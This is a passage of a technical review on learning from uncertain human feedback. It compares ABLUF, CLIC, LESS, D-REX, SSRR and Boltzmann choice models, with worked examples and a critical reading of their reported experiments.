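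The width also determines how much one "bad" counts against one "good". At width 1, a "good" at level 3 multiplies the odds of level 4 against level 3 by about 0.6, while a "bad" multiplies them by 40, so one "bad" outweighs seven "goods". SABL may keep the lamp at level 3 forever if an easygoing user praises that level seven times in ten. Because one "bad" counts for so much in ABLUF with its width held at 1, ABLUF leaves level 3 at the first "bad" with a probability of 92%, and otherwise leaves it later.

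The same sensitivity makes ABLUF vulnerable to mistaken feedback. ABLUF assumes that people criticise the preferred action at most 1% of the time, well below the 8.5% error rate that Loftin and colleagues estimated for two of their studies. If a user has praised level 4 five times and then presses "bad" by accident, ABLUF moves on to level 3 or 5.

Mistaken praise is worse because of the missing minimum. Suppose a strict user who wants level 5 presses "good" at level 1 by accident, then presses "bad" until level 5 appears. With the width held at 1, ABLUF shows levels 1, 2, 3, 4, 1 and 2 before it reaches level 5, so the user presses "bad" six times, compared with three on average for SABL.

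### Inferring the preferred actions and the width together

A designer rarely knows a new user's width, so ABLUF estimates it while it learns. It starts with a random policy and then repeats four steps:

1. It takes the action it currently considers the preferred one.
2. It adds the state, the action and the trainer's feedback to its record.
3. It re-estimates the preferred action in every state, keeping the width fixed.
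4. It adjusts the width slightly, keeping the preferred actions fixed.

Steps 3 and 4 are separate because expectation maximisation, the procedure I-SABL uses for its unknown quantities, becomes intractable here. It would have to average over every possible width, and widths have no upper limit.

Step 3 therefore treats only μ⁺ and μ⁻ as hidden and weights each pair of values by how well it explains the whole record, as I-SABL does. Then, for each state, it picks the action that gives that state's feedback the highest average log-probability.

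He and colleagues are inconsistent about which values of μ⁺ and μ⁻ they consider. Their integrals let μ⁺ go up to 1 − ε regardless of μ⁻, but their text caps it at 1 − μ⁻, and their stated prior density of 2 is consistent only with the cap. The cap would exclude any trainer who reliably praises good actions and reliably criticises bad ones. This makes no difference if the trainer never stays silent, because both parameters cancel, but it could distort how the algorithm interprets silence.

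Step 4 has to fit the width without knowing μ⁺ or μ⁻, so He and colleagues use ratios. Dividing the probability of praise at some action by the probability of praise at the preferred action cancels μ⁺ and leaves G(d), which depends only on the distance and the width. In their example, a trainer praises one action 50% of the time and the preferred action 90% of the time, a ratio of 0.56. If the two actions are one step apart, a width of 1 gives a ratio of 0.61, which is slightly too high, and a width of 0.92 fits exactly. For criticism, they compare against the action farthest from the preferred one, where criticism should be most common.

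The algorithm squares the difference between the predicted and observed ratios and moves the width a little in the direction that reduces it, a method known as gradient descent. The gradient contains a factor of 1/σ³, which would make the steps tiny for large widths, so He and colleagues multiply the step size by σ³ to remove it. (Their printed gradient for criticism ends in the wrong factor, the predicted ratio instead of G(d). Both are positive, so the width would still move the right way, only by the wrong amount.)

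These ratios use the algorithm's current guess of the preferred action. If the guess is wrong, the ratios are wrong, and the estimated width can drift from its true value.

### People training a dog

He and colleagues tested ABLUF on 40 people who trained a virtual dog to catch rats. A rat appeared at one of four edges of the screen and ran to one of six points on that edge, and the dog chose one of the same six points. The researchers randomly chose a preferred point on each edge, and the rat ran to points near it more often than to distant ones. The closer the dog was to the rat, the more likely it was to catch it.

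Actions in this task get worse with distance from the best one, whereas in the dog task of Loftin and colleagues any wrong direction let the rat through. If the preferred point is the third of the six, the dog catches the rat 71% of the time there, 55% one point further along, 26% at two points and 7% at three. Even the best choice fails more than a quarter of the time, so the task is also a fair test of ABLUF's tolerance for uncertain trainers.

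Each participant trained the dog with ABLUF, I-SABL and UCB in random order, without knowing which was which. Training at each edge lasted at most 15 steps and ended early if the participant was satisfied. ABLUF finished in fewer steps, caught more rats per step and ended with a policy closer to the best one. All three differences were statistically significant (p < 0.01).

The task suits ABLUF unusually well. Those catch rates decline almost exactly along a Gaussian with a width of 1.4. A participant who simply pressed "good" after every catch would therefore praise the dog in just the way that ABLUF assumes, without having any graded opinion about the dog's choices. (Criticism would fit less well, since the same participant would press "bad" after 29% of the best choices.)

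### People training a lamp

In the other experiment with people, forty students taught a real remote-controlled bulb with ten brightness levels how bright they wanted it for reading, watching videos and talking. Besides ABLUF, I-SABL and UCB, they used a fourth method, QUERY, in which they picked levels directly with numbered buttons. When participants were happy with a level, they stayed in that light for a minute to make sure they still liked it before moving on.

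The researchers counted the steps each method needed and measured discomfort by adding up the distance between the level shown and the preferred level at every step. The final column of this table is the ratio of the two averages.

| Method | Total distance per state | Steps per state | Distance per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCB | 40.48 | 14.72 | 2.75 |
| I-SABL | 23.22 | 8.21 | 2.83 |
| Direct choice (QUERY) | 17.75 | 7.85 | 2.26 |
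| ABLUF | 13.33 | 5.96 | 2.24 |

ABLUF did best on both measures, again at p < 0.01. It took 27% fewer steps than I-SABL and was 21% closer at each step, as one would expect from an algorithm that can skip a level when neighbouring levels have been criticised.

ABLUF's win over direct choice is more surprising. He and colleagues explain that people can't tell which level they want without comparing similar ones, and that they overshoot, for example by jumping from a level that is too bright to a very dark one. But ABLUF's only advantage over direct choice was that it took fewer steps, and people may have tried more levels just to explore when they could choose the levels themselves.

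The bigger problem is that He and colleagues defined the preferred level as whatever level the participant had accepted by the end. A method that led people to settle for a level close to the one they actually preferred would therefore score well, since it would finish early and its distances would be measured from the level they settled for. The direct choices could have served as an independent check, but He and colleagues do not report whether a participant ended up at the same level with all four methods.

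The totals are also hard to reconcile with He and colleagues' definition of distance as the sum of squared differences in level. Trying each of ten levels once would add up to at least 85, yet UCB, which normally starts by trying every level, averaged 40 over almost 15 steps. Unsquared differences would fit better. Alternatively, UCB may not have tried every level, because the printed formula swaps the two counts in its exploration term, and an algorithm that followed it literally would favour levels it had already tried often. The comparison between ABLUF and I-SABL does not depend on this, but the margin over UCB may not mean much.

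### Simulated trainers

He and colleagues also ran both tasks with simulated trainers, which let them fix the true width at 1 and vary the size of the problem. They compared ABLUF with BLUF, a simpler version that uses a fixed width, and tested BLUF with widths of 0.1, 1 and 3. ABLUF started with a width of 3 and had to estimate the true width.

BLUF with the correct width did best, and ABLUF came second, ahead of BLUF with either wrong width. More actions made the task harder for every method. In the smallest dog task, with three actions and two states, ABLUF and BLUF did about equally well, and He and colleagues suggest that even an inaccurate model such as I-SABL's can solve a problem this simple.

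ABLUF usually estimated the width well. Its estimates were poorest in the smallest setting, where it found the preferred actions before collecting much feedback, and with nine actions and four states, where 15 steps per state were too few.

These results show that a wrong width hurts performance. At width 0.1, one "good" at a near miss counts as much as about eleven "bads", and the simulated trainers praise actions one step from the best 61% as often as they praise the best one. BLUF would often get stuck on such an action for most of its 15 steps. SABL, in which one "bad" cancels one "good", would not get stuck this way, so the poor result for width 0.1 does not count against the uniform model.

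The simulated trainers so far followed the same Gaussian that ABLUF assumes. To test ABLUF without this match, He and colleagues generated trainers with random feedback probabilities, for four states and six actions. The only constraint was that the best action had the highest probability of praise and the lowest probability of criticism. ABLUF still beat I-SABL and UCB.

He and colleagues call this the worst case and take it as evidence that ABLUF is robust. The result is encouraging, but a trainer who systematically praised one distant action nearly as often as the best would be harder to learn from than random trainers, because the praise would pull ABLUF's estimate towards the levels in between.

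The result also makes it less clear why ABLUF performs better. Apart from its peak at the best action, these trainers' praise was unrelated to distance, so ABLUF's advantage cannot come from interpreting distance correctly. Two other explanations seem plausible. ABLUF abandons a praised action after fewer criticisms than I-SABL does, which helps whenever trainers praise several actions. After mixed feedback, it also tends to choose actions in the middle of the range, which keeps the average distance from the best action low even when it has learned nothing.

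The experiments support ABLUF as a whole more than they support grading by distance. ABLUF differs from I-SABL in at least three ways. It links neighbouring actions, allows for praise of actions that are not the best, and adapts to the trainer. I-SABL also ran with a fixed error rate of 10%, far too low for trainers who praise near misses more than half as often as the best action. To separate these effects, it would help to let I-SABL fit its error rate to each trainer, and to run ABLUF with the brightness levels in scrambled order. Scrambling would remove the benefit of distance and leave everything else in place.

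All of these tasks are also small, with at most ten actions in a natural order, and none of the actions affects which state comes next.

### Later work

No other research group appears to have tested ABLUF against a uniform model since. The most direct reuse seems to be *Learning Behaviors with Uncertain Human Feedback using Speech Recognition*, a university project by ja2la that takes the original code and replaces the key presses with spoken feedback.

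ABLUF fits one width for all states, so a user who is fussy about light for reading but easygoing about light for conversation gets a compromise. Scherf, Turan and Koert (2022) argue in *Learning from Unreliable Human Action Advice in Interactive Reinforcement Learning* that people are often unreliable only in some states, and they estimate trust for each state separately. Their algorithm, LUNAA, learns from advice on which action to take and from the task's reward. Trust in the advice is limited by the weakest of three indicators: how consistent the advice has been, how much reward has followed from it, and how hesitant the person seemed, based on response time and facial movement.

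In a simulated grid world where the advice was wrong in one state, LUNAA with the first two indicators learned faster than a method that gradually relies more on its own policy, equally in every state, provided the wrong advice varied. When the wrong advice was always the same, LUNAA had an advantage only with the simulated signs of hesitation.

LUNAA's measure of consistency is itself uniform. It takes up to ten recent pieces of advice for a state, finds the share for a given action, and rescales that share so that 50% or less counts as 0 and 100% counts as 1. If a user has asked for level 4 seven times and level 3 three times, level 4 has a consistency of 0.4. Its consistency would also be 0.4 if the other three requests had been for level 1, although a user who wavers between neighbouring levels is surely a more reliable guide than one who wavers between bright and dim.

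## Distance between actions and loss of value

ABLUF measures mistakes in steps along the lamp's brightness scale, but the user's actual loss is in comfort. The number of steps can stand in for that loss only if the difference in value between the chosen action and the best one changes with the distance between them in the right way.

### When distance can stand in for value

Write a⋆ for the best action in state s. Distance can stand in for the value gap if it satisfies a bound and an ordering:

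Bound: Δ(s, a) ≤ L × d(a, a⋆) for some constant L

Ordering: Δ(s, a) < Δ(s, b) whenever d(a, a⋆) < d(b, a⋆)

The bound limits how much value an action close to the best one can lose. The ordering lets a learner that has only the distances rank the actions correctly. The reading lamp example satisfies both conditions, with L = 2. If tired eyes spoilt the film completely, the bound would still hold, with L = 5, but the ordering would fail, because level 5 would be worse than level 2 despite being nearer to the best level.

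With a finite number of actions, some L always satisfies the bound, because L can be as large as the largest gap. The bound is therefore useful only when L is small enough to rule out losses that matter.

A learner that only needs to keep its total loss down can do without the ordering. Schmittle, Choudhury and Srinivasa (2021), in *Learning Online from Corrective Feedback*, assume that the teacher has a hidden loss for every action and cannot state it. The learner converts each piece of feedback into a stand-in loss that it can compute. Two assumptions connect the losses:

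- Compare the learner's action with the action that has the lowest stand-in loss. The difference in stand-in loss must be at least as large as the difference in hidden loss.
- Switching to that lowest-loss action must achieve at least a fraction α of the improvement that the truly best action would bring.

The total hidden loss over T rounds, minus the total for the best actions, then grows no faster than √T/α, provided that some policy the learner can represent fits the stand-in losses almost perfectly. If the teacher names the best action and the stand-in loss is L times the distance from it, the first assumption is exactly the bound above.

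A uniform stand-in loss also qualifies if it is large enough. Schmittle and colleagues trained a simulated racecar that chose among 64 short trajectories at each step. When the teacher named a trajectory, that trajectory got a loss of 0 and the other 63 got 100 each. When the teacher compared two trajectories, a trajectory's loss was its distance from the preferred one minus its distance from the rejected one. In the house where the teacher wanted the car to avoid doors, the hidden loss fell to nearly zero within 5,000 steps under both schemes.

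The ordering matters when the learner can't take the best action, or hasn't found it yet, and has to choose among the others.

### A cliff, five colours and a lopsided taste

Suppose a robot walks beside a cliff and can follow one of five lines, numbered from 1 to 5 towards the edge. Line 3 is best. Lines 2 and 4 each lose 1 point, line 1 loses 2, and line 5 is over the edge and loses 1,000. Line 5 is two lines away from line 3, so L must be at least 500 for the bound to hold. The bound then allows a loss of 500 at line 4, where the true loss is 1. If the best line ran right along the edge and the robot could choose any position, no L would be large enough, because even the smallest step could take it over the edge.

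This can mislead ABLUF badly. Suppose all five lines start at 20% and the trainer praises line 4 as a near miss. With a width of 1, lines 3 and 5 each rise to a 26% probability of being the preferred line. If the robot keeps to line 4 and the trainer then presses "bad", lines 3 and 5 tie as the most likely. A trainer who wants line 3 could easily give this feedback, and ABLUF would then have an even chance of picking line 5, the drop.

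SABL is also unsafe here. Because both presses were about line 4, it would still rate lines 1, 2, 3 and 5 equally likely. Neither feedback model can represent that one mistake is a thousand times worse than another. That information has to come from elsewhere, such as the task's reward or a penalty set by the designer.

Another problem is that when actions have no natural order, ABLUF's result depends on how the designer numbers them. Suppose the lamp offers five colours, numbered 1 to 5 in the order red, yellow, green, blue and purple. If the user praises yellow and blue (2 and 4), ABLUF with a width of 1 puts 56% on green. If the designer had swapped the numbers of red and green, the same two presses would have put 56% on red.

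The designer could instead place every colour one step from every other. ABLUF's formulas would then give all the wrong colours the same probability of praise, making the graded model uniform. Both the bound and the ordering would hold, but the ordering would only rank the best colour above the rest.

People can also mind errors in one direction more than the other. Suppose a user wants brightness level 3 and loses 3 points for each step too bright but 1 point for each step too dim. The gaps at levels 1 to 5 are 2, 1, 0, 3 and 6. The bound holds with L = 3, but the ordering fails because level 4 is closer to level 3 than level 1 is, but worse.

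If this user praises levels 1, 2 and 3 once each and criticises levels 4 and 5, ABLUF with a width of 1 assigns a probability of 74% to level 2, 19% to level 1 and 7% to level 3. The error at least does the user little harm, because a symmetrical curve puts its estimate near the middle of the praised levels, which extend farther in the direction the user minds less. Counting each step up as three steps would restore the ordering, but the designer would first have to know the direction and size of the asymmetry.

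### Praise at levels 2 and 8

Suppose a lamp has nine levels, and its user likes a dim glow for the evening or full light for reading, but dislikes anything in between. The lamp has shown levels 2 and 8 and received "good" for both. If level k is the preferred one, the squared distances to the two praised levels add up to 2(k − 5)² + 18, so ABLUF's formulas give

P(k | both presses) ∝ exp(−(k − 5)² / σ²)

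The 18 cancels, as the constant did before. With a width of 1, level 5 gets 56%, the same as level 3 got when the user praised levels 2 and 4. In general, two praises h steps either side of a midpoint add 2h² to every candidate's sum, so the distance between them doesn't affect the result.

The distance between the praises does affect how surprising they are. For praise at levels 2 and 4, with level 3 preferred, the factor for both praises was e⁻¹, or about 1 in 3. For praise at levels 2 and 8, with level 5 preferred, it is e⁻⁹, or about 1 in 8,000. A learner could take such a low number as a sign that its model is wrong. But Bayes' rule with a fixed width only compares the candidates with each other, and levels 2 and 8 do even worse than level 5, because each makes praise at the other almost impossible.

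A learner that could adjust the width would learn from the surprise. Suppose it starts by treating widths of 1 and 3 as equally likely. After praise at levels 2 and 8, a width of 3 is more than 8,000 times as likely as a width of 1, compared with 7 times after praise at levels 4 and 6. The next table shows what each width implies, including after the lamp tries level 5 and the user presses "bad".

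| Feedback | Width | Level 2 | Level 5 | Level 8 | Most likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "good" at 2 and 8 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 0% | 5 |
| "good" at 2 and 8 | 3 | 7% | 19% | 7% | 5 |
| the same, then "bad" at 5 | 1 | 0% | 3% | 0% | 4 and 6 |
| the same, then "bad" at 5 | 3 | 17% | 1% | 17% | 2 and 8 |

With a width of 3, one "bad" returns the lamp to a level the user likes. If the width stayed at 1, the user would press "bad" eight times, at levels 5, 4, 6, 3, 7, 5, 4 and 6, before the lamp returned to level 2 or 8. ABLUF fits its width differently, using ratios that depend on its current guess, so it may not widen this quickly. SABL would never have left the two praised levels, since it assigns a 36% probability to each.

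However, no width makes levels 2 and 8 the favourites after the two praises alone, because the model assumes a single best action. If it measured distance to the nearest good level instead, level 5 would be three steps away and could be the worst of the levels between 2 and 8, which matches the user's experience.

### Corrections as sets of acceptable actions

CLIC (Contrastive policy Learning from Interactive Corrections) relies less on the distance between actions. Li, Pérez-Dattari and colleagues (2026) designed it in *From Action Labels to Sets* for robots whose teachers correct their actions. Behavioural cloning treats the corrected action as the exact target, whereas CLIC uses it to define a set of acceptable actions, which should contain at least one optimal action but may contain others.

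Let r be the robot's action and h the corrected one. The simplest set is a half-space, which contains every action at least as close to h as to r. If the user moves the five-level lamp from level 1 to level 3, the half-space contains levels 2 to 5, including level 2 because it is equally close to both. When actions have several dimensions, such as the velocities of a robot arm, a half-space is too large to be very informative. CLIC therefore generates more pairs of better and worse actions and keeps only the actions that lie in all their half-spaces. The result approaches a cone that opens in the direction of the correction.

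The alternative is a ball around the corrected action, with radius (1 − ε) × d(r, h), where ε is between 0 and 1. With ε = 0.5, the nudge to level 3 gives a radius of 1, so the set contains levels 2, 3 and 4. As ε approaches 1, the ball shrinks to level 3 alone and CLIC becomes ordinary cloning.

Because teachers make mistakes, CLIC softens the edge of the set. For a half-space, the probability that action a belongs to it is

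m(a) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[d(a, r) − d(a, h)] / T))

where a smaller T makes the edge sharper. CLIC multiplies m(a) by the current policy's probability of a and rescales the results to get a target distribution. The loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the target to the policy, a measure of how badly the policy's probabilities match the target's. In practice CLIC estimates both distributions from a sample of actions that always includes r and h.

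Suppose the policy starts with 20% probability on each of the lamp's five levels and T is half a level. The nudge from level 1 to level 3 gives a target of 1% on level 1, 14% on level 2 and 28% on each of levels 3, 4 and 5. If the policy matches that target and the user later nudges the lamp from level 5 to level 4, the next target has 38% on each of levels 3 and 4, 19% on level 2 and 5% on level 5. With cloning, the target would have been level 3 after the first correction and both levels 3 and 4 after the second.

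Multiplying by the current policy preserves what it learned from earlier corrections. Li and colleagues also tried weighting all sampled actions equally, which performed much worse, probably because the sets include poor actions.

Li and colleagues prove that the overlap of the sets shrinks to the optimal actions if the policy keeps trying actions inside the overlap, the teacher has some chance of correcting each bad one, and every set contains an optimal action. These assumptions are much weaker than the bound and the ordering. The best action only has to be on the correct side of the boundary, and the gaps can be any size. But the proof covers only a single connected region of good actions. If the nine-level lamp's user moves it from 5 to 4 one evening and from 5 to 6 another, the half-spaces do not overlap. For such cases they rely on a policy that can have several peaks. It is an energy-based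 model, a neural network that scores each action and makes those with low scores more probable.

CLIC was tested on four simulated tasks, such as pushing a T-shaped block into place or lifting an object with two arms. A scripted expert supplied the corrections. The table gives average success rates, recalculated from the results for each task because some of the published averages do not match those results.

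| Corrections | CLIC, half-spaces | CLIC, balls | Diffusion Policy | Implicit cloning | Pairwise ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 95% | 97% | 96% | 58% | 11% |
| With random noise | 91% | 94% | 34% | 20% | 4% |
| Direction wrong by 45° | 88% | 96% | 30% | 32% | 0% |
| Direction only, no size | 93% | 0% | 2% | 18% | 3% |

Diffusion Policy and implicit cloning treat the corrected action as an exact target. Pairwise ranking only learns to prefer the corrected action to the robot's own, which leaves the probabilities of all other actions almost unconstrained.

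The last row shows how much the choice of set matters. When the teacher gives only a direction, CLIC records h as a small step from r in that direction. Suppose the lamp is at level 1, the user asks for "brighter" and the software records level 2. A ball around level 2 with a radius below 1 leaves out level 4, which the user wants, while the half-space includes it. Exact targets also fail here, because the old correction to level 2 pulls the lamp back after it has reached level 4.

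The designer therefore has to know what kind of correction the teacher gives. In one task, the cone worked less well with accurate corrections when its opening angle exceeded 120°, because it included too many bad actions. When corrections were off by 45°, the cone worked less well at angles below 90°, because it could exclude the best action.

With human teachers and a real robot arm, CLIC succeeded in pushing a T-shaped object into a U-shaped one from eight of ten difficult starting positions, compared with three for Diffusion Policy and one for implicit cloning. In a ball-catching task where people gave only directions, the robot ended up catching the ball on the first attempt 40% of the time and within two attempts every time. Unlike SABL, CLIC doesn't learn anything when the teacher gives no feedback.

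*CueLearner* (Schiavi, Cramariuc and colleagues, 2025) uses value to define the direction in feedback such as "more to the left". The direction is the one in which Q rises fastest from the current action, scaled to length 1, so it doesn't indicate how far to go. This definition doesn't require a single best level for the nine-level lamp, so feedback could point down from level 4 and up from level 6. It gives no direction on a flat stretch before a cliff, where Q doesn't change.

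Schiavi and colleagues train a network to predict these directions, then apply it repeatedly to improve the robot's proposed action. If the designer knows that the best action is close to the original proposal, the method can also cap the total distance moved. With simulated feedback, the method needed about a fifth as many labels as "good" or "bad" feedback did to get the same speed-up in a billiards game, and almost a tenth as many in a navigation task.

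### Options that resemble one another

LESS (Limiting Errors due to Similar Selections) uses the distance between the options a person could have chosen. It modifies the Boltzmann model, in which an option's probability is proportional to the exponential of its reward. *LESS is More* (Bobu, Scobee and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of two equally good routes around an obstacle, one to the left and one to the right. The Boltzmann model gives each a probability of 50%. Adding two more routes almost identical to the right-hand one lowers the left-hand route's probability to 25%, although the person still has much the same choice between left and right.

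LESS corrects this by dividing each option's weight by its total similarity to all the options, itself included:

P(o) ∝ exp(R(o)) / Σ s(o, o′)

The similarity s is a Gaussian function of distance, as in ABLUF, but here the distance is between two options rather than between an action and the preferred one. It is usually measured on features of the options, such as how close a route comes to an obstacle. If the three right-hand routes count as identical to each other and completely different from the left-hand one, the weight of each is divided by 3, and the left-hand route's probability returns to 50%.

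Bobu and colleagues tested this with 77 people recruited online. Among those who saw one route on each side, 47.5% of choices went left. A separate group of 37 saw three routes on the right instead of one, and 41% of them went left. That result differed significantly from the 23% predicted by the Boltzmann model, but not from the 47.5% predicted by LESS. With so few people, the test could easily have missed a modest error in LESS. The participants also favoured one of the right-hand routes over the other two, which neither model predicted.

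The correction also affects what a robot infers from a demonstration. When a person picks a route with many similar alternatives, a robot using the Boltzmann model learns too little from the choice, because each alternative lowers the probability the model assigns to the chosen route. The robot learns too much when the route has few similar alternatives. In simulations, each model inferred the person's goal better when the demonstrations came from that same model, so the advantage of LESS depends on people choosing the way it assumes.

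Twelve people then guided a robot arm as it carried a coffee mug. The robot couldn't consider every possible path, so it compared each demonstration with a random sample of paths. When the task was to keep the mug away from a laptop, LESS gave more consistent results across different samples of up to 100 paths, and the two models were equally consistent with samples of 300 and 1,000. When the researchers pooled all twelve demonstrations, LESS was less consistent than the other model. They couldn't check which model was more accurate, because nobody knew the participants' true rewards.

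In LESS, reward still determines how good each option is, and distance only prevents near-duplicates from counting as separate choices. LESS therefore does not assume that actions near the best one are nearly as good, and it uses neither the bound nor the ordering. It does depend on choosing features that capture what people see as similar.

### Noise as a measure of distance

For a whole sequence of actions, counting steps on a scale becomes impractical. D-REX (Disturbance-based Reward Extrapolation) measures how much randomness went into the sequence instead. Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019), in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, start with a few imperfect demonstrations and proceed as follows:

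1. Train a policy to imitate the demonstrations by behavioural cloning.
2. Run this policy with different amounts of noise. At noise level η, it takes a random action with probability η and its own action otherwise.
3. Rank every run with less noise above every run with more.
4. Train a reward function to agree with these rankings, then use reinforcement learning to find a policy that maximises it.

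The method doesn't require anyone to judge the runs. It assumes only that the demonstrations are better than random behaviour and that adding noise makes performance worse. The actions don't need to have an order. In a task with one choice, such as picking a colour, the expected value falls linearly from that of the cloned policy at noise level η = 0 to the average over all actions at η = 1.

D-REX measures distance from the demonstrator's behaviour, which may itself be far from the best. The hope is that whatever makes less noisy runs better can also be used to learn behaviour better than the demonstrations. In tests on two simulated robots and seven Atari games, D-REX outperformed the best demonstration in every task except Pong. In Beam Rider, for example, it averaged 7,220 points, compared with 2,216 for the best demonstration. But the demonstrations came from partly trained programs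 instead of people, and the D-REX scores are from the best of three training runs. Its very high score in Q\*bert came from a known loophole that allows almost unlimited points.

Over many steps, most of the loss in performance can occur at low levels of noise. Suppose a walk beside the cliff takes 100 steps and one random action in five is fatal. An otherwise perfect policy finishes 82% of its walks when 1% of its actions are random, 37% at 5%, 2% at 20% and practically none at 50% or 100%.

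D-REX ignores this, because it uses only the order of the noise levels. Chen, Paleja and Gombolay (2020), in *Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration via Self-Supervised Reward Regression*, prove a consequence for three runs. Hold the rewards r₁ and r₃ of the least and most noisy runs fixed. The ranking loss is then smallest when the gap between r₁ and r₂ equals the gap between r₂ and r₃, so r₂ is their midpoint. With noise levels of 0%, 1% and 100%, the run at 1% would get half the reward, as would a run at 50% if that were the middle level. On the cliff walk, the correct shares are 82% and almost nothing. (A real reward function scores individual states, so it may not be free to put r₂ exactly at the midpoint.)

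Their own method, SSRR (Self-Supervised Reward Regression), estimates how performance depends on noise. They first measured this relationship in five Atari games and five simulated robot tasks, and found that an S-shaped curve fitted it well:

σ(η) = c / (1 + exp(−k(η − x₀))) + y₀

Here x₀ is the noise level at which performance changes fastest, k sets how sharply it changes, and c and y₀ set the height of the curve. The curve explained 99.6% of the variation on average, compared with 81.2% under D-REX's assumption.

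SSRR has no access to the true reward, so it starts with a rough one. This reward and an initial policy come from adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), which trains a reward function to distinguish demonstrations from the policy's behaviour while the policy learns to imitate the demonstrations. SSRR then runs the policy at different noise levels, scores the runs with the rough reward and fits the S-curve to the scores. Finally, it trains a new reward function so that the total reward for each run matches the height of the curve at that run's noise level. A variant called Noisy-AIRL also adds noise during the first stage to make the rough reward more reliable for noisy runs.

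The next table shows how well each learned reward correlated with the true one. Each of the two methods appears twice, once with noisy runs from Noisy-AIRL and once with runs from behavioural cloning, which the original D-REX used.

| Simulated robot | SSRR, Noisy-AIRL runs | D-REX, Noisy-AIRL runs | SSRR, cloned runs | D-REX, cloned runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.85 |
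| Hopper | 0.94 | 0.88 | −0.05 | −0.02 |
| Ant | 0.97 | 0.20 | 0.65 | 0.62 |

Chen and colleagues emphasise the comparison between the first and last columns, which differ in both the curve and the source of the runs. The curve makes almost no difference with cloned runs, but with the better runs it helps slightly on two robots and enormously on the third. So a better measure of distance helped only when the rough reward and the runs were good enough to fit the measure to.

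Policies trained on SSRR's reward scored about 2.6 to 3.3 times as much as the best demonstration, while those trained on D-REX's reward scored about 1.3 to 1.8 times as much. On a real robot arm that learned a topspin table-tennis stroke from five human demonstrations, SSRR's return shots were 32% faster than the demonstrator's. The arm had to move smoothly, so the researchers could not use random actions and instead counted the small disturbances added to each stroke, from zero to eight.

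Later work has kept the idea of ranking by noise. *Towards Sample-efficient Apprenticeship Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration* (2021) builds on SSRR and aims to learn from fewer samples. *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Using Learned Dynamics Models* (2023) runs the noisy policy inside a learned simulation of the environment, and ranks every human demonstration above every run of the cloned policy. If the simulation includes a cliff, a robot trained this way can learn how bad random steps beside it would be without taking them.

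## Models in which costlier mistakes are rarer

On the cliff walk, D-REX's random actions include the fatal step as often as any harmless one. A person might wander a little to the safe side, but would hardly ever step off the edge. A learner that infers what people want from their choices therefore has to assume something about their mistakes, especially whether worse ones are rarer. A model in which they are rarer depends only on the value of each option, so it works as well for unordered options, such as five colours, as for ordered ones, such as five brightness levels.

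### Two models of a person who makes mistakes

The constant-error model gives the best option a fixed probability and divides the rest equally. With n options and an error rate of ε,

P(a) = 1 − ε if a is the best option, and ε / (n − 1) for every other a.

Applied to the long-run value of actions, the Boltzmann model that LESS modifies is

P(a) = exp(β × Q⋆(s, a)) / Σ exp(β × Q⋆(s, b)), where the sum runs over all options b.

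The number β is the rationality coefficient. At β = 0 the person chooses at random, and as β grows she chooses the best option almost every time. Multiplying top and bottom by exp(−β × V⋆(s)) gives an equivalent form that contains only value gaps:

P(a) ∝ exp(−β × Δ(s, a))

With β = 1, every extra point of value lost makes a mistake 2.7 times rarer.

Psychologists and economists call this formula the Luce–Shepard choice rule, after work from the late 1950s. Inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from someone's behaviour, adopted it later. The field's first methods assumed that the person never erred. According to *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022), several groups then arrived at the Boltzmann model at about the same time, for different reasons.

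Game theorists had faced the same choice earlier. In 1975 Reinhard Selten asked which equilibria of a game remain if players might make any possible move by mistake, with some small probability. His definition allows all mistakes to be equally likely. Roger Myerson added a condition in 1978 that if one mistake is worse than another, its probability must be at most a small fraction of the other's. If three moves are worth 10, 9 and 0 and the fraction is one tenth, probabilities of about 90%, 9% and 0.9% meet the condition. The same probabilities would meet it if the moves were worth 10, 1 and 0, because only the ranking of the moves matters. In 1995 Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey introduced quantal response equilibrium, in which the probabilities depend on the size of the loss. Players choose better moves more often and take into account that other players make the same kind of error.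 In the most common version, the probabilities follow the Boltzmann formula.

### Options worth 10, 9 and 0

Suppose a person repeatedly chooses among options A, B and C, worth 10, 9 and 0. The following compares a Boltzmann chooser with β = 1 to a constant-error chooser who picks A as often as the Boltzmann chooser does.

| | A (worth 10) | B (worth 9) | C (worth 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann, β = 1 | 73% | 27% | 0.003% |
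| Constant error, ε = 27% | 73% | 13.5% | 13.5% |

A learner can work backwards from the Boltzmann chooser's frequencies to the values:

ln(P(A) / P(B)) = β × (10 − 9) and ln(P(A) / P(C)) = β × (10 − 0)

If β is known, the learner can calculate both value gaps from this. If not, it can still calculate that C's gap is ten times B's. In either case, it cannot determine the values themselves, because adding 100 to all three would leave every choice probability the same.

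The gap for C is hard to measure in practice because the person picks C only about once in 30,000 choices. A learner that has watched 1,000 choices has probably never seen C picked, in which case it can conclude with 95% confidence only that C's gap is above about 5.5. Boltzmann choices are therefore most informative about near misses and much less informative about disasters, which people rarely choose.

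The constant-error chooser's choices show that A is best and how often she errs, but not how B compares with C. They would look the same if B were worth 9.99 and C were worth −1,000. If she had to choose between B and C alone, she would usually pick B, so the learner could find the whole ranking by having her compare every pair of options. Those comparisons still would not show that C is far worse than B.

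Now suppose the learner assumes the Boltzmann model with β = 1, but the data come from the constant-error chooser. Each wrong option gets a value gap of ln(73 / 13.5), which is 1.69. This overstates the gap for B, which is 1, and greatly understates the gap for C, which is 10. A different β would rescale both numbers but keep them equal. The result also depends on how many wrong options there are. If 100 of them shared the same 27%, each would appear to be 5.6 points worse than A, although the person makes mistakes no more often than before. (LESS deals with a related problem.)

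The learner has still identified the best option, but it can choose wrongly when it has to weigh risks. Suppose it must choose between B for certain and a coin toss that gives A or C. B is worth 9 points and the toss is worth 5 on average. The learner estimates that B is 1.69 points worse than A and that the toss is only 0.84 points worse, so it takes the toss and gets 4 points less on average than it would have with B.

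### Judging behaviour by its regret

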